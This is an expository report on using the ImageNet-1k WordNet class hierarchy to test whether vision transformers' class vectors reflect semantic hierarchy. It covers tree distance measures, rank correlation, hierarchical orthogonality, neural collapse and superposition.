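# The ImageNet-1k class hierarchy as ground truth for studying feature geometry

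## What ImageNet-1k, WordNet and feature geometry are

ImageNet-1k is a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as goldfish, husky and trimaran. Each class is an entry in WordNet, a dictionary database that links every noun meaning to more general ones. Computer vision researchers assembled the collection to compare image classifiers. People who study the inside of neural networks now also use it, because they know beforehand that a husky is a dog and a dog is a mammal, and can check whether a network's internal vectors reflect those relations. A network's feature geometry is the lengths of the vectors it uses to represent concepts, and the angles and distances between them.

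### WordNet

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton began WordNet in 1985. WordNet groups words into synsets, which are sets of words that share one meaning. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of "board", which belongs to one synset with "plank" and to another with "committee". WordNet's editors connect synsets by labelled pointers. The pointer relevant here links a synset to its hypernym, the more general synset above it, as from maple to tree and from tree to plant. One synset lies below another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y", a linguistic criterion that doesn't depend on what the things look like.

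The relation is transitive, so a maple, which is a tree, is also a plant. Miller (1995) explains that a noun synset usually has only one hypernym, which is why the nouns form a hierarchy. A synset with two hypernyms has two paths upward, so the structure is only approximately a tree.

Miller and colleagues call WordNet's noun hierarchy an inheritance system, in which a specific noun has all the features of its hypernym and at least one more that distinguishes it from its siblings. A collie, for example, has all the features of a dog, plus at least one that distinguishes it from other kinds of dog. Theories of hierarchy in neural networks use much the same idea, with vectors in place of dictionary entries.

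### How the 1,000 classes came about

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets, both general and specific, with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. One branch they show runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog to husky, with sample photographs at every level.

The ImageNet team searched for candidate photographs by sending each synset's synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian translation. If a synset's dictionary definition contained a word from a parent synset, they also searched with that word added, such as "whippet dog" as well as "whippet". The hierarchy therefore slightly influenced which photographs came back. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then voted on whether each photograph matched the synset. Finer categories needed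 more votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave a confidence of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat". By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets.

ImageNet-1k is the subset of ImageNet used for an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked the classes. In the first year they drew available synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 synsets, partly because the new task of marking an object's position made no sense for a class such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, and the list has stayed fixed since. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50 validation and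 100 test images per class.

The classes were always chosen so that none is an ancestor of another. If "husky" is a class, "dog" cannot be. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the result as a trimmed version of the ImageNet hierarchy, and it is trimmed at both ends. A chosen synset may have children in the full ImageNet, which the challenge ignores. The 1,000 classes are therefore the leaves of the trimmed tree, though not always of WordNet. In this report, "leaf class" means a leaf of the trimmed tree.

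The rule makes sense for a competition in which each photograph has exactly one correct label, because a photograph of a husky could otherwise be labelled both "husky" and "dog". But it complicates the study of geometry, because ImageNet-1k has no photographs labelled "dog" and a classifier trained on it has no output for "dog". To find where a network represents the general concept, researchers have to construct it from the breeds, by averaging or some other method, and the answer can depend on the method.

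The competition's classification track ended in 2017, according to the 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, but the labels and the class hierarchy above them are still in use. The textbook reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. This rate is the share of images whose correct label was not among a model's top five guesses.

### What a vision transformer does with an image

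A vision transformer is an image classifier built from the same parts as a language model. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design.

The model first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model. The model then adds a second learned vector to each patch's vector to encode its position, because the later steps would otherwise have no information about where the patch came from.

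The model places one extra position, the class token, in front of the 196 patches. The token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, so this vector contains no information about the particular photograph.

All 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 32 in the largest model Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained. Each layer has two parts. In the first, called attention, every position takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others. In the second, a small network transforms each position separately. The model adds each part's output to its input, so the vectors change incrementally. The class token gathers information from the patches layer by layer.

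After the last layer the model rescales the class token's vector, and the result, call it y, stands for the whole image. The patches have no further role. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted a model to ImageNet-1k, they attached a single linear layer that holds a list of 768 weights for every class. The score of class c is the dot product of its weights with the image's vector, plus in most implementations a constant:

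score(c) = w(c) · y + b(c)

A standard function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

This procedure does not use the WordNet tree. The labels are 1,000 interchangeable numbers, and the usual training loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct one. Mistaking a husky for a malamute therefore gives the same loss as mistaking it for a trimaran, if the probability of "husky" is the same in both cases. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also started the final layer's weights at zero, so any pattern among those weights must come from training.

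However, many of these models were trained earlier on ImageNet-21k, the full collection of about 21,000 classes, where "dog" is a label with its own photographs. If such a model has a clear "dog" direction, it may not have learned the category from breeds alone.

### Three objects called "class embedding"

"Embedding" just means a vector that stands for something, and the phrase "class embedding" can refer to three different vectors in the machinery above.

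Each image produces its own class token state at every layer, so two photographs of huskies give two different vectors. The token is named for its use in classification and does not represent any particular class.

Each class c has its own class vector, w(c) in the formula. The model's 1,000 class vectors are part of its weights, so a researcher can read them without running the model on any images. Only a model with a classification layer has class vectors.

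Each class also has a class mean, which a researcher computes by running the model on many images of that class, such as huskies, and averaging the class token's states. Class means can be computed at every layer, and for models that never had a classification layer. They depend on the images, so a mislabelled photograph shifts them directly.

Class vectors and class means can have different geometries. Adding the same vector v to all 1,000 class vectors changes every score for a given image by the same amount, v · y, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The angles between the class vectors, however, change. A statement such as "the vectors for husky and malamute are 40 degrees apart" therefore depends on a choice of origin that the model's predictions do not determine. Differences between class vectors, such as husky minus malamute, do not depend on the origin.

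### Features, directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. It may be as simple as a vertical edge or as general as "animal". Researchers differ on whether a feature has to be something a person could name.

Researchers usually hypothesize that a network represents each feature as a direction in its vector space. For example, there might be a direction for fur. The further an image's vector extends along that direction, as measured by the dot product, the more strongly the network represents fur. A classification layer already works this way for its 1,000 classes, but it is only a hypothesis that other features do too.

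In superposition, a network represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software toolkit for studying vision models, uses superposition to explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three can share it at 120 degrees, but activity along one then also registers along the other two, with half the strength and the opposite sign. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, but 1,000 class vectors in 768 dimensions cannot all be exactly perpendicular. Some must overlap whatever the network has learned, so overlap alone is not evidence of a hierarchy.

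A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for separating such overlapping directions. This second, smaller network learns to rebuild the first network's vectors from a large dictionary of units, each with its own direction, using only a few units at a time. The aim is for each unit to correspond to one intelligible feature. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs that go from 768 dimensions to 49,152 units. The number of active units varies by model. They report more than 500 per image patch in one vision model, compared with 12 to 74 per word fragment in a small language model. When they limited the number to 64 or 128, some units still responded to several unrelated things.

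### Why a known list of concepts helps

Researchers who train an SAE with 49,152 units usually name a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. The names can be convincing, but this method cannot show which concepts the dictionary lacks, or whether ten units for different kinds of dog reflect the network accurately or are a fault of the SAE. Most interpretability methods have some form of this problem, because nobody wrote down beforehand what the network should contain.

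The ImageNet-1k classes are a list of concepts that the classifier must tell apart, and WordNet supplies the relations among them, which were fixed years before anyone trained a vision transformer. A researcher can therefore make predictions that could turn out to be false, for instance that husky should lie nearer to malamute than to trimaran, or that all the dog breeds should share a component that the sailing boats lack.

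In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a 2024 post written with Neel Nanda, Joseph calls the 1,000 classes a makeshift "dictionary" that falls short of covering visual concepts. The post compares vision with language models, whose fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries has no visual counterpart. In the post's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet-1k has a class for the goldfinch but not for the other four.

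Joseph's post also applies the final classification layer to individual patches and to earlier layers, where it does not normally operate. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, it labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, even though the model was trained to give one label per picture. But it labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel and a group of children as "abaya", which Joseph attributes partly to the small vocabulary. At an intermediate layer it labelled the cat as a dog, and Joseph suggests that the network had recognised only an animal by that point. That may be right, though the evidence is one photograph. The classification layer has outputs only for leaf classes, so it would show a representation of "animal" as one of those classes and hide the higher-level categories that matter for studying hierarchy.

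A more basic limit than the gaps in the list is that the tree is ground truth only about the labels. A husky is a dog by the construction of WordNet, and no experiment on a network could overturn that. Nobody has ground truth about whether a given network has anything that corresponds to "dog", or whether its husky vector relates to it as the tree would suggest. A network could classify all 1,000 classes perfectly and group them by colour, by typical background, or by whether they are usually indoors. A mismatch with WordNet would then be a finding about the network and not an error in it. The same mismatch could also come from a poor measure of distance or from wrong labels on the photographs.

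Miller and colleagues based WordNet's noun hierarchy on a theory of human memory, and they recount how the evidence for it came to be disputed. In 1969, Collins and Quillian found that people confirm "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and take longest to confirm "A canary has skin". This pattern makes sense if singing is stored with canary, flying with bird and skin with animal, and each step up the tree takes time. Later experiments fit less well, because people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although the tree links both to "bird" in the same way. Many psychologists concluded that memory for nouns is not an inheritance system. Miller and colleagues kept the tree and suggested that reaction times measure something other than distance in meaning, perhaps how people use the words.

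## How the label tree is turned into distances between classes

WordNet records that a corgi is a kind of dog, but not how far a corgi is from a tabby cat. To compare the label tree with a network's vectors, a researcher first needs a 1,000 × 1,000 table of the distances between classes. The distance from husky to malamute is normally the same as from malamute to husky, and every class is at distance zero from itself, so only 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 cells need to be filled in. Filling them requires several decisions that the researcher can't make from WordNet alone.

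### From labels to a tree

The first task is to look up each class's synset and follow its hypernym links up to "entity", the most general noun. Some synsets have two hypernyms. For dog, NLTK, a Python library for processing text, lists both canine and domestic animal. The route through canine passes through carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate before reaching animal, and takes 13 steps to reach entity. Domestic animal is directly below animal, so the route through it takes 8 steps. Every dog breed in ImageNet-1k inherits both routes.

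Together, the routes of all 1,000 classes form a graph. A researcher can measure distances on this graph directly, but then has to choose which route to use, and the choice can change the result noticeably. For example, *Python 3 Text Processing with NLTK 3 Cookbook*, a programming manual, reports a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.38 between dog and cookbook. This measure is twice the depth of their lowest common ancestor divided by the sum of their own depths. The lowest common ancestor is "whole", a very general synset at depth 4 if entity has depth 1. Cookbook has depth 12, and dog has depth 9 by way of domestic animal, so the similarity is 8/21, or 0.38. By way of canine, dog has depth 14, and the similarity would be 8/26, or 0.31.

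Several research groups instead convert the graph into a tree, where each synset has one parent and any two classes have exactly one route between them. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) keep the longest route from each class to the root, because they expect it to discriminate best between classes. If two routes tie, they take the one that adds fewer new synsets. For the dog breeds, this rule keeps canine and drops domestic animal, so a network that grouped dogs with other domesticated animals would not score higher for doing so.

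Other groups prune the hierarchy differently. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) goes through the synsets with several parents in an arbitrary order and deletes all but one parent of each. The resulting tree has 927 leaves, so some of the 1,000 classes have no leaf of their own. *BREEDS* (2020) rearranges the hierarchy by hand, on the grounds that WordNet classifies word meanings rather than objects, and leaves out classes that do not fit.

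Bertinetto and colleagues then removed the few categories with a single child, since such a category does not separate any two classes. If ImageNet-1k contained only one of its two corgi breeds, this step would delete "corgi" and put the remaining breed directly under "dog". The distances thus depend partly on which classes the competition's organisers chose. Finally, the researchers moved bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights by hand, because WordNet had placed them under abstract concepts and every class needed to fall under "physical entity". The finished tree covers 608 ImageNet classes and is 13 levels high.

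### Four kinds of distance

In the formulas below, m is the lowest common ancestor of classes a and b, depth(x) is the number of steps from x up to the root, and n(x) is the number of classes at or below x.

The simplest measure counts the steps from one class to the other:

path(a, b) = depth(a) + depth(b) − 2 × depth(m)

*Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of steps between two classes in the tree the tree-induced error, because it applies the measure to the true class and a model's guess. A network scores better if it places two classes close together when few WordNet entries lie between them. Every step counts as the same length.

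Bertinetto and colleagues use the height of the lowest common ancestor, which is the number of steps from it down to the deepest class below it. They divide by the height of the whole tree when they need a value between 0 and 1:

height distance(a, b) = height(m) / height(root)

This measure depends only on m, the smallest category that contains both classes, and not on how far below it either class lies. A network scores well if it keeps the members of a small category closer to each other than to outsiders. Other papers use similar names for variants of this measure. Luo and colleagues take the larger of the two classes' distances to m, while *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) takes the average. If one class is 12 steps below m and the other 8, the first variant gives 12 and the second 10.

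Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, prefer information content, because step counts are vulnerable to an unbalanced tree. They give every class the same probability, 1/1,000, and every category the sum of its classes' probabilities. The information content of x is I(x) = −log2(n(x)/1,000), which is 0 for the root and about 10 for a single class. Their distance is

information distance(a, b) = I(a) − I(m) = log2 n(m)

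The second equality holds because a single class has n(a) = 1. The distance grows by one bit each time the shared category doubles in size, however many dictionary levels that takes. The fewer classes a category contains, the more credit a network gets under this measure for keeping them together.

Older information measures estimate the probabilities from word counts in a body of text. Resnik's similarity is I(m), Lin's is 2I(m) / (I(a) + I(b)), and Jiang and Conrath's is 1 / (I(a) + I(b) − 2I(m)). Their values depend on the text used. In NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, switching from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, to the Book of Genesis lowers the Resnik similarity of dog and cat from 7.9 to 7.2 and the Jiang-Conrath similarity from 0.45 to 0.29. If all classes have equal probabilities, however, I(a) and I(b) are the same for every pair, so all three measures rank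 the pairs in the same order as log2 n(m). Bertinetto and colleagues also tried the Jiang-Conrath distance for scoring classifiers' mistakes and saw no meaningful difference from height.

The fourth kind compares sets of ancestors. If A is the set containing a and all its ancestors, and B is the same for b, then

overlap(a, b) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and 1 − overlap serves as a distance. Overlap rewards a long shared ancestry relative to what the classes do not share, so two classes deep in the tree can have a high overlap even if several steps separate them. A small detail of the definition matters too. If a class does not count as a member of its own set, two classes with the same parent have identical sets and an overlap of 1, as if they were the same class. Luo and colleagues also divide the intersection by the size of only one of the two sets. That version depends on which class comes first,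 so the table is no longer symmetric.

### Two corgis, a husky, a tabby and a cookbook

The Pembroke and the Cardigan are the two kinds of corgi in ConceptNet's *en corgi (n)*, an entry linked to WordNet, and corgi is directly below dog. Husky is below working dog in the branch that Deng and colleagues published, so it is at least two steps below dog. The branch may omit a level, which would lengthen the path but not change the common ancestor. A tabby is a domestic cat, and its path goes up through cat and feline to carnivore, where it joins the path from the dogs. Cookbook is not an ImageNet-1k class, but the Wu-Palmer value above puts it eight steps below "whole". Basenji and dalmatian, both directly below dog, are a useful extra pair.

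The values below use the longest route for every class, before single-child categories are removed. They assume about 120 classes under dog and about 160 under carnivore.

| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Path length | Information distance (bits) | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pembroke and Cardigan | corgi | 2 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Basenji and dalmatian | dog | 2 | 6.9 | 0.88 |
| Pembroke and Siberian husky | dog | 4 or more | 6.9 | 0.78 or less |
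| Pembroke and tabby | carnivore | 8 | 7.3 | 0.60 |
| Pembroke and cookbook | whole | 20 | just under 10 | 0.17 |

Under every measure, the Pembroke is nearest to the other corgi and furthest from the cookbook, but the measures differ on much of what lies between. By path length, the basenji and the dalmatian are exactly as close as the two corgis. By information distance, they are almost six bits further apart than the corgis, and exactly as far apart as the Pembroke and the husky. Comparing the Pembroke with a tabby instead of a husky at most doubles the path length but barely changes the information distance, because dogs already make up most of the carnivore classes.

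Two distance measures can also rank the same pairs in opposite orders. Wn, another Python library for WordNet, gives a five-step path from dog to squirrel that passes through placental, while the Pembroke and the tabby are eight steps apart. The dog and the squirrel are therefore the closer pair by path length, but the more distant pair by the height of the common ancestor, because placental is above carnivore, the common ancestor of the Pembroke and the tabby. The same network vectors could therefore agree with WordNet on one measure and disagree on another.

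### Why uneven depth matters

WordNet has many levels where English has many words, so the number of steps between two synsets is a poor guide to how different the things look. The two corgis are two steps apart, and so are "container" and "conveyance", which are both directly below "instrumentality" and cover objects as different as buckets and ships. If a network's vectors separate containers from conveyances far more widely than the two corgis, this is a disagreement with the tree when measured by path length, although almost anyone would call it sensible.

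The classes also stop at different levels of detail. According to *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), 350 of the 1,000 classes have more specific synsets below them in WordNet. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) finds that for most classes in the 608-class tree, no other class shares an ancestor one level up. Even the mildest confusion on these classes therefore has a large distance, which raises the average for every network.

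*BREEDS* dealt with uneven depth by placing "dog" by hand at the same level as "cat" and "flower", even though WordNet divides dogs far more finely. This requires judging which categories are comparable. Information distance does not, but it depends on which classes the competition includes. Two breeds whose lowest shared ancestor is "dog" are 6.9 bits apart because ImageNet-1k has about 120 breeds. Without the 90 that the organisers added in 2012, about 30 would remain, and the same two breeds would be 4.9 bits apart. Grouping the breeds differently, for example by ancestry, would also change the distances.

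Uneven depth distorts path length, and uneven sampling distorts information distance, so neither measure is the correct one. A result is more convincing if it holds under both.

### Comparing the table with a model's distances

Researchers compute the model's table of distances from its class vectors or class means. A common choice is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, though straight-line distance works too. These distances have no natural relation to the steps or bits that measure tree distance, so there is no reason to expect a class eight steps away to be exactly four times as far in the model as a class two steps away. Researchers therefore often compare only the order of the pairs, using rank correlation. They rank all 499,500 pairs of classes once by tree distance and once by model distance, then measure how well the two rankings agree.

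Shi and colleagues give the two standard formulas, which they use for comparing classifiers' scores, but which apply equally to tables of distances. With N pairs of classes, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Kendall's coefficient considers every two pairs of classes and checks whether both tables put them in the same order (concordant) or in opposite orders (discordant):

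τ = (concordant − discordant) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a network puts the Cardigan at distance 0.2 from the Pembroke, the tabby at 0.4, the husky at 0.5 and the cookbook at 0.9. The tree puts the husky closer to the Pembroke than the tabby, so two of the four ranks are off by one, and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the six comparisons between distances, five are concordant and one is discordant, so Kendall's coefficient is 4/6, or about 0.67. Rescaling either table changes neither coefficient as long as the order of the pairs stays the same.

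Unlike this example, real tables contain many tied pairs, because tree distances take few different values. In a tree of 13 levels, height has at most 13 values for pairs of different classes, and the 608 classes of Bertinetto and colleagues form 184,528 such pairs. The Spearman formula above is exact only without ties. With ties, the usual method gives tied pairs their average rank and computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks. Kendall's formula as written cannot reach 1 if the tree has ties, so statisticians use a corrected version. The "rank correlation with WordNet" reported in two papers may therefore be two different quantities, even if both were computed from the same vectors.

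The cells of the table are also not independent. Moving one class's vector changes 999 of them, so a significance test that treats them as 499,500 separate observations will greatly overstate the evidence. Shuffling the class names and recomputing the correlation gives a fairer baseline.

A single coefficient for the whole table also barely reflects fine distinctions. The roughly 120 dog breeds form 7,140 pairs with each other (1.4% of all pairs) and 105,600 pairs with other classes (21%). If a network arranged the breeds at random but kept them apart from everything else, the correlation would fall very little. To test whether a network represents the two corgis as similar, a researcher has to compute the correlation among the dogs alone.

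## What hierarchy and superposition predict about class vectors

A rank correlation with the WordNet tree is hard to interpret without an expected value, and theories of how networks arrange concepts predict different values. In one theory, the vectors of any two dog breeds share a component that the vectors of sailing boats lack. In another, all 1,000 classes in a fully trained classifier are equally far apart, so the distances between them don't reflect the tree.

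### Concepts as vectors

The most definite claims about hierarchy come from work on language models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of such a model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). This step works like an image classifier's final layer, with a vector for the preceding text in place of the image's vector and token vectors in place of class vectors, so much of the argument also applies to ImageNet-1k.

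Park and colleagues define a general concept by the set of tokens that belong to it. "Mammal" is the set containing "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on. It is below "animal" in the hierarchy because every mammal token is also an animal token. In ImageNet-1k, "dog" would be the set of about 120 breeds.

They then say that adding a vector for "animal" to the text's vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. A vector that changed those odds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Conference slides of the same title by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) give the example of the unfinished sentence "I have a", where adding the animal vector should raise "tiger" and "dog" by the same amount relative to "flower" and "car".

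This requirement has strong consequences. If g(a) is the vector of token a, adding a vector v to the text's vector changes the log-odds of token a against token b by

v · (g(a) − g(b))

Adding the animal vector must not change the odds of "tiger" against "dog", so the vector has the same dot product with both. The same is true of every pair of animals and every pair of non-animals, so all animal tokens have one value along the vector and all other tokens have a lower one. With a suitable choice of origin, the lower value is 0. Park and colleagues then set the vector's length equal to the higher value. Without this step, "animal" would be only a direction, and subtracting directions has no definite meaning.

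Now subtract the animal vector from the mammal vector. The difference has a dot product of zero with every non-animal, so adding it only affects whether an animal is a mammal. The animal vector must not affect that, and Park and colleagues conclude that the two are at right angles:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

This is hierarchical orthogonality. There are three related theoretical results. The animal vector is at right angles to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. The difference between the animal and plant vectors is also at right angles to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. Finally, successive steps down one branch, such as from animal to mammal and from mammal to dog, are at right angles to each other.

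A small example in four dimensions satisfies all the conditions on one branch. Let animal be (3, 0, 0, 0), mammal (3, 2, 0, 0), bird (3, 0, 2, 0) and dog (3, 2, 0, 1). Each child keeps its parent's coordinates and adds a new one. The cosine of the angle between dog and mammal is 0.96, between mammal and bird 0.69, and between dog and bird 0.67. Related concepts have similar vectors, even though the difference between each child and its parent is at right angles to the parent. The theory does not fix the lengths 3, 2 and 1, so it predicts right angles and shared components but no particular cosine for husky and malamute.

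Park and colleagues prove that, for natural categories, the vectors for a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile are the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of the triangle and the tetrahedron to any number of corners. A simplex is regular if all its edges are the same length.

The step from "does not affect" to "at right angles" depends on how one measures angles, and the model's predictions leave this open. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix, and every text vector by the inverse of its transpose, changes the angles but none of the scores. Park and colleagues use a causal inner product, which is a way of measuring angles that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary freely, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors. This means subtracting the mean and then rescaling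 so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

g = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ − mean of γ)

where γ is a token's original vector. Hierarchical orthogonality is therefore a claim about whitened vectors, and the raw weights of a model could violate it without contradicting the theory.

### The WordNet test on language models

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a language model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They kept the WordNet synsets that had at least 50 words in that vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. For each synset they looked for a direction along which its words have nearly the same value, and other words have different values.

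To check that such vectors exist, the researchers estimated each one from 70% of a synset's words and tested it on the remaining 30%. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of the synset and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out average also fell to about 0. The vectors therefore capture something the words of a synset have in common.

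They also added the difference between two parent concepts to the text's vector and recorded how the log-odds between tokens changed. The plus-or-minus values are standard deviations over token pairs.

| Difference added | Change for the parent pair | Child pair | Change for the child pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
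| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, moving from plant to animal multiplies the odds of an animal word by about 170 and leaves the odds of a mammal word versus a reptile word unchanged. But the spread around that average is large, since a change of 1.22 in the log-odds more than triples the odds. The intervention therefore disturbs many individual pairs of words, in directions that cancel out. The representations are only approximate, and Park and colleagues did not expect training to produce exact ones.

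To test hierarchical orthogonality, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random concept. But it was also close to 0 with shuffled token vectors, because the mammal words are still a subset of the animal words after shuffling. To remove this effect, they estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines then stayed near 0 for the real vectors and moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Only this last comparison supports the claim that the right angles reflect meaning.

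### Equal distances under neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues after a classifier labels its training images correctly. The images of each class gather at their class mean, the class means become equally far apart, and the class vectors line up with the class means. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work proved this arrangement to be the only optimal one for the standard classification loss with a penalty on large weights.

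The arrangement is a regular simplex, and its angles are easy to work out. Take n vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, with the same cosine c between every two. The squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c, which must be 0, so

c = −1/(n − 1)

For 1,000 classes this cosine is −0.001, an angle of 90.06 degrees. Husky is then exactly as far from malamute as from trimaran. Because all pairs of classes are the same distance apart in the model, the rank correlation with WordNet distances is undefined.

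The proofs use a simplification called the unconstrained features model, in which researchers ignore the images and assume training can set each image's final vector freely. Only the labels distinguish huskies from trimarans in that model, which helps explain why the optimum treats all classes alike. A real network computes the final vector from pixels, and similar photographs tend to produce similar vectors. Neural collapse is therefore best understood as the limit a classifier would approach if the images didn't constrain its final vectors. How close a given vision transformer comes to this limit has to be measured.

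### How much room 1,000 classes need

In a space with d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can all be equally far apart. Three such points fit in a plane as a triangle, but four need a third dimension. A regular simplex of 1,000 class vectors, all equally far apart, therefore needs at least 999 dimensions. The Large vision transformer (ViT-L) has 1,024, but the Base model (ViT-B) has only 768, so its class vectors cannot all be equally far apart.

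The unavoidable departure is tiny, though. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible value of the largest overlap (absolute cosine) among n vectors in d dimensions, where n is greater than d:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The proof uses the n × n matrix of cosines, which has 1s on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are positive, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the n diagonal 1s and dividing by the number of remaining entries, n(n − 1), gives an average squared cosine of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest squared cosine must be at least this average.

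For 1,000 classes the bound is 0.017 at width 768 and 0.040 at width 384, the width of the Small model. These overlaps are about 1 and 2.3 degrees away from a right angle. There may be no arrangement that reaches the bound exactly for the worst pair, but some always reach it for the root-mean-square overlap. Even random directions have a typical overlap of only 0.036 at width 768. The number of classes therefore constrains the geometry little, and lack of space would not explain a cosine of 0.3 between a husky and a malamute in ViT-B.

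A hierarchy can fit into far fewer dimensions than a simplex. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, calculate a minimum for a tree with L levels and b children per category. They require hierarchical orthogonality at every step and a regular simplex for every group of siblings. By the last branching, the right angles to everything above have used up L dimensions, and a regular simplex of b siblings needs another b − 1. The minimum is therefore

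d ≥ L + b − 1

For WordNet, they give a depth of 14 and at most 25 children per category, so this comes to 14 + 25 − 1 = 38.

The condition is necessary but does not guarantee a good arrangement exists. It counts only one path down the tree and lets all other branches reuse the same dimensions, so the same direction could separate two corgis and two kinds of boat. The exact theory of Park and colleagues forbids such reuse, because a change between corgis must not affect the odds between boats. If each class also counts as a concept, every class needs a direction along which it stands out while the other 999 have equal values. That is possible only if no class vector lies in the flat space through the others, which again requires 999 dimensions. So the exact theory cannot hold for all 1,000 classes in ViT-B, though an approximate version can.

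A more practical problem is that whitening the class vectors with the unchanged language-model procedure would erase the hierarchy. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, or 125 tokens per dimension, and whitening them leaves plenty of structure. ImageNet-1k has barely more classes than ViT-B has dimensions. For whitened vectors of equal length, the squared cosines of one vector with all the others add up to about n/d − 1, which is 124 for Gemma-2B but only 0.3 for the class vectors of ViT-B. Even if a dog breed's entire sum came from the 119 other breeds, its typical cosine with them would be 0.05. In ViT-L, whitening the class vectors by their own covariance always produces a perfect regular simplex, whatever their original arrangement, unless some vectors are exact combinations of others. Estimating the covariance from other data, such as the class vectors of a model trained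 on all 21,000 ImageNet classes, would avoid this problem.

### Where superposition puts related features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a very small network arranges more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses a list of n feature values x into m numbers and tries to recover the list:

recovered x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Most features are absent from most inputs. The researchers generated the inputs, so they could decide which features occur together.

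If features are independent and rare, the network learns to represent more of them than it has dimensions, often in regular shapes, such as a pentagon for five features in a plane. Elhage and colleagues call the crosstalk between overlapping directions interference. Positive interference produces a false reading, but negative interference does no harm when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the negative number to 0.

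Correlated features, which tend to occur together, ended up at right angles when the network had room. With less room, the network placed them side by side, and with still less it merged them into one direction that represented their sum. In one experiment, six features in three correlated pairs formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the researchers made the features more common, each pair collapsed into a single direction. The network let features that never occur together overlap, and the overlap tended to be negative, meaning that the features pointed away from each other.

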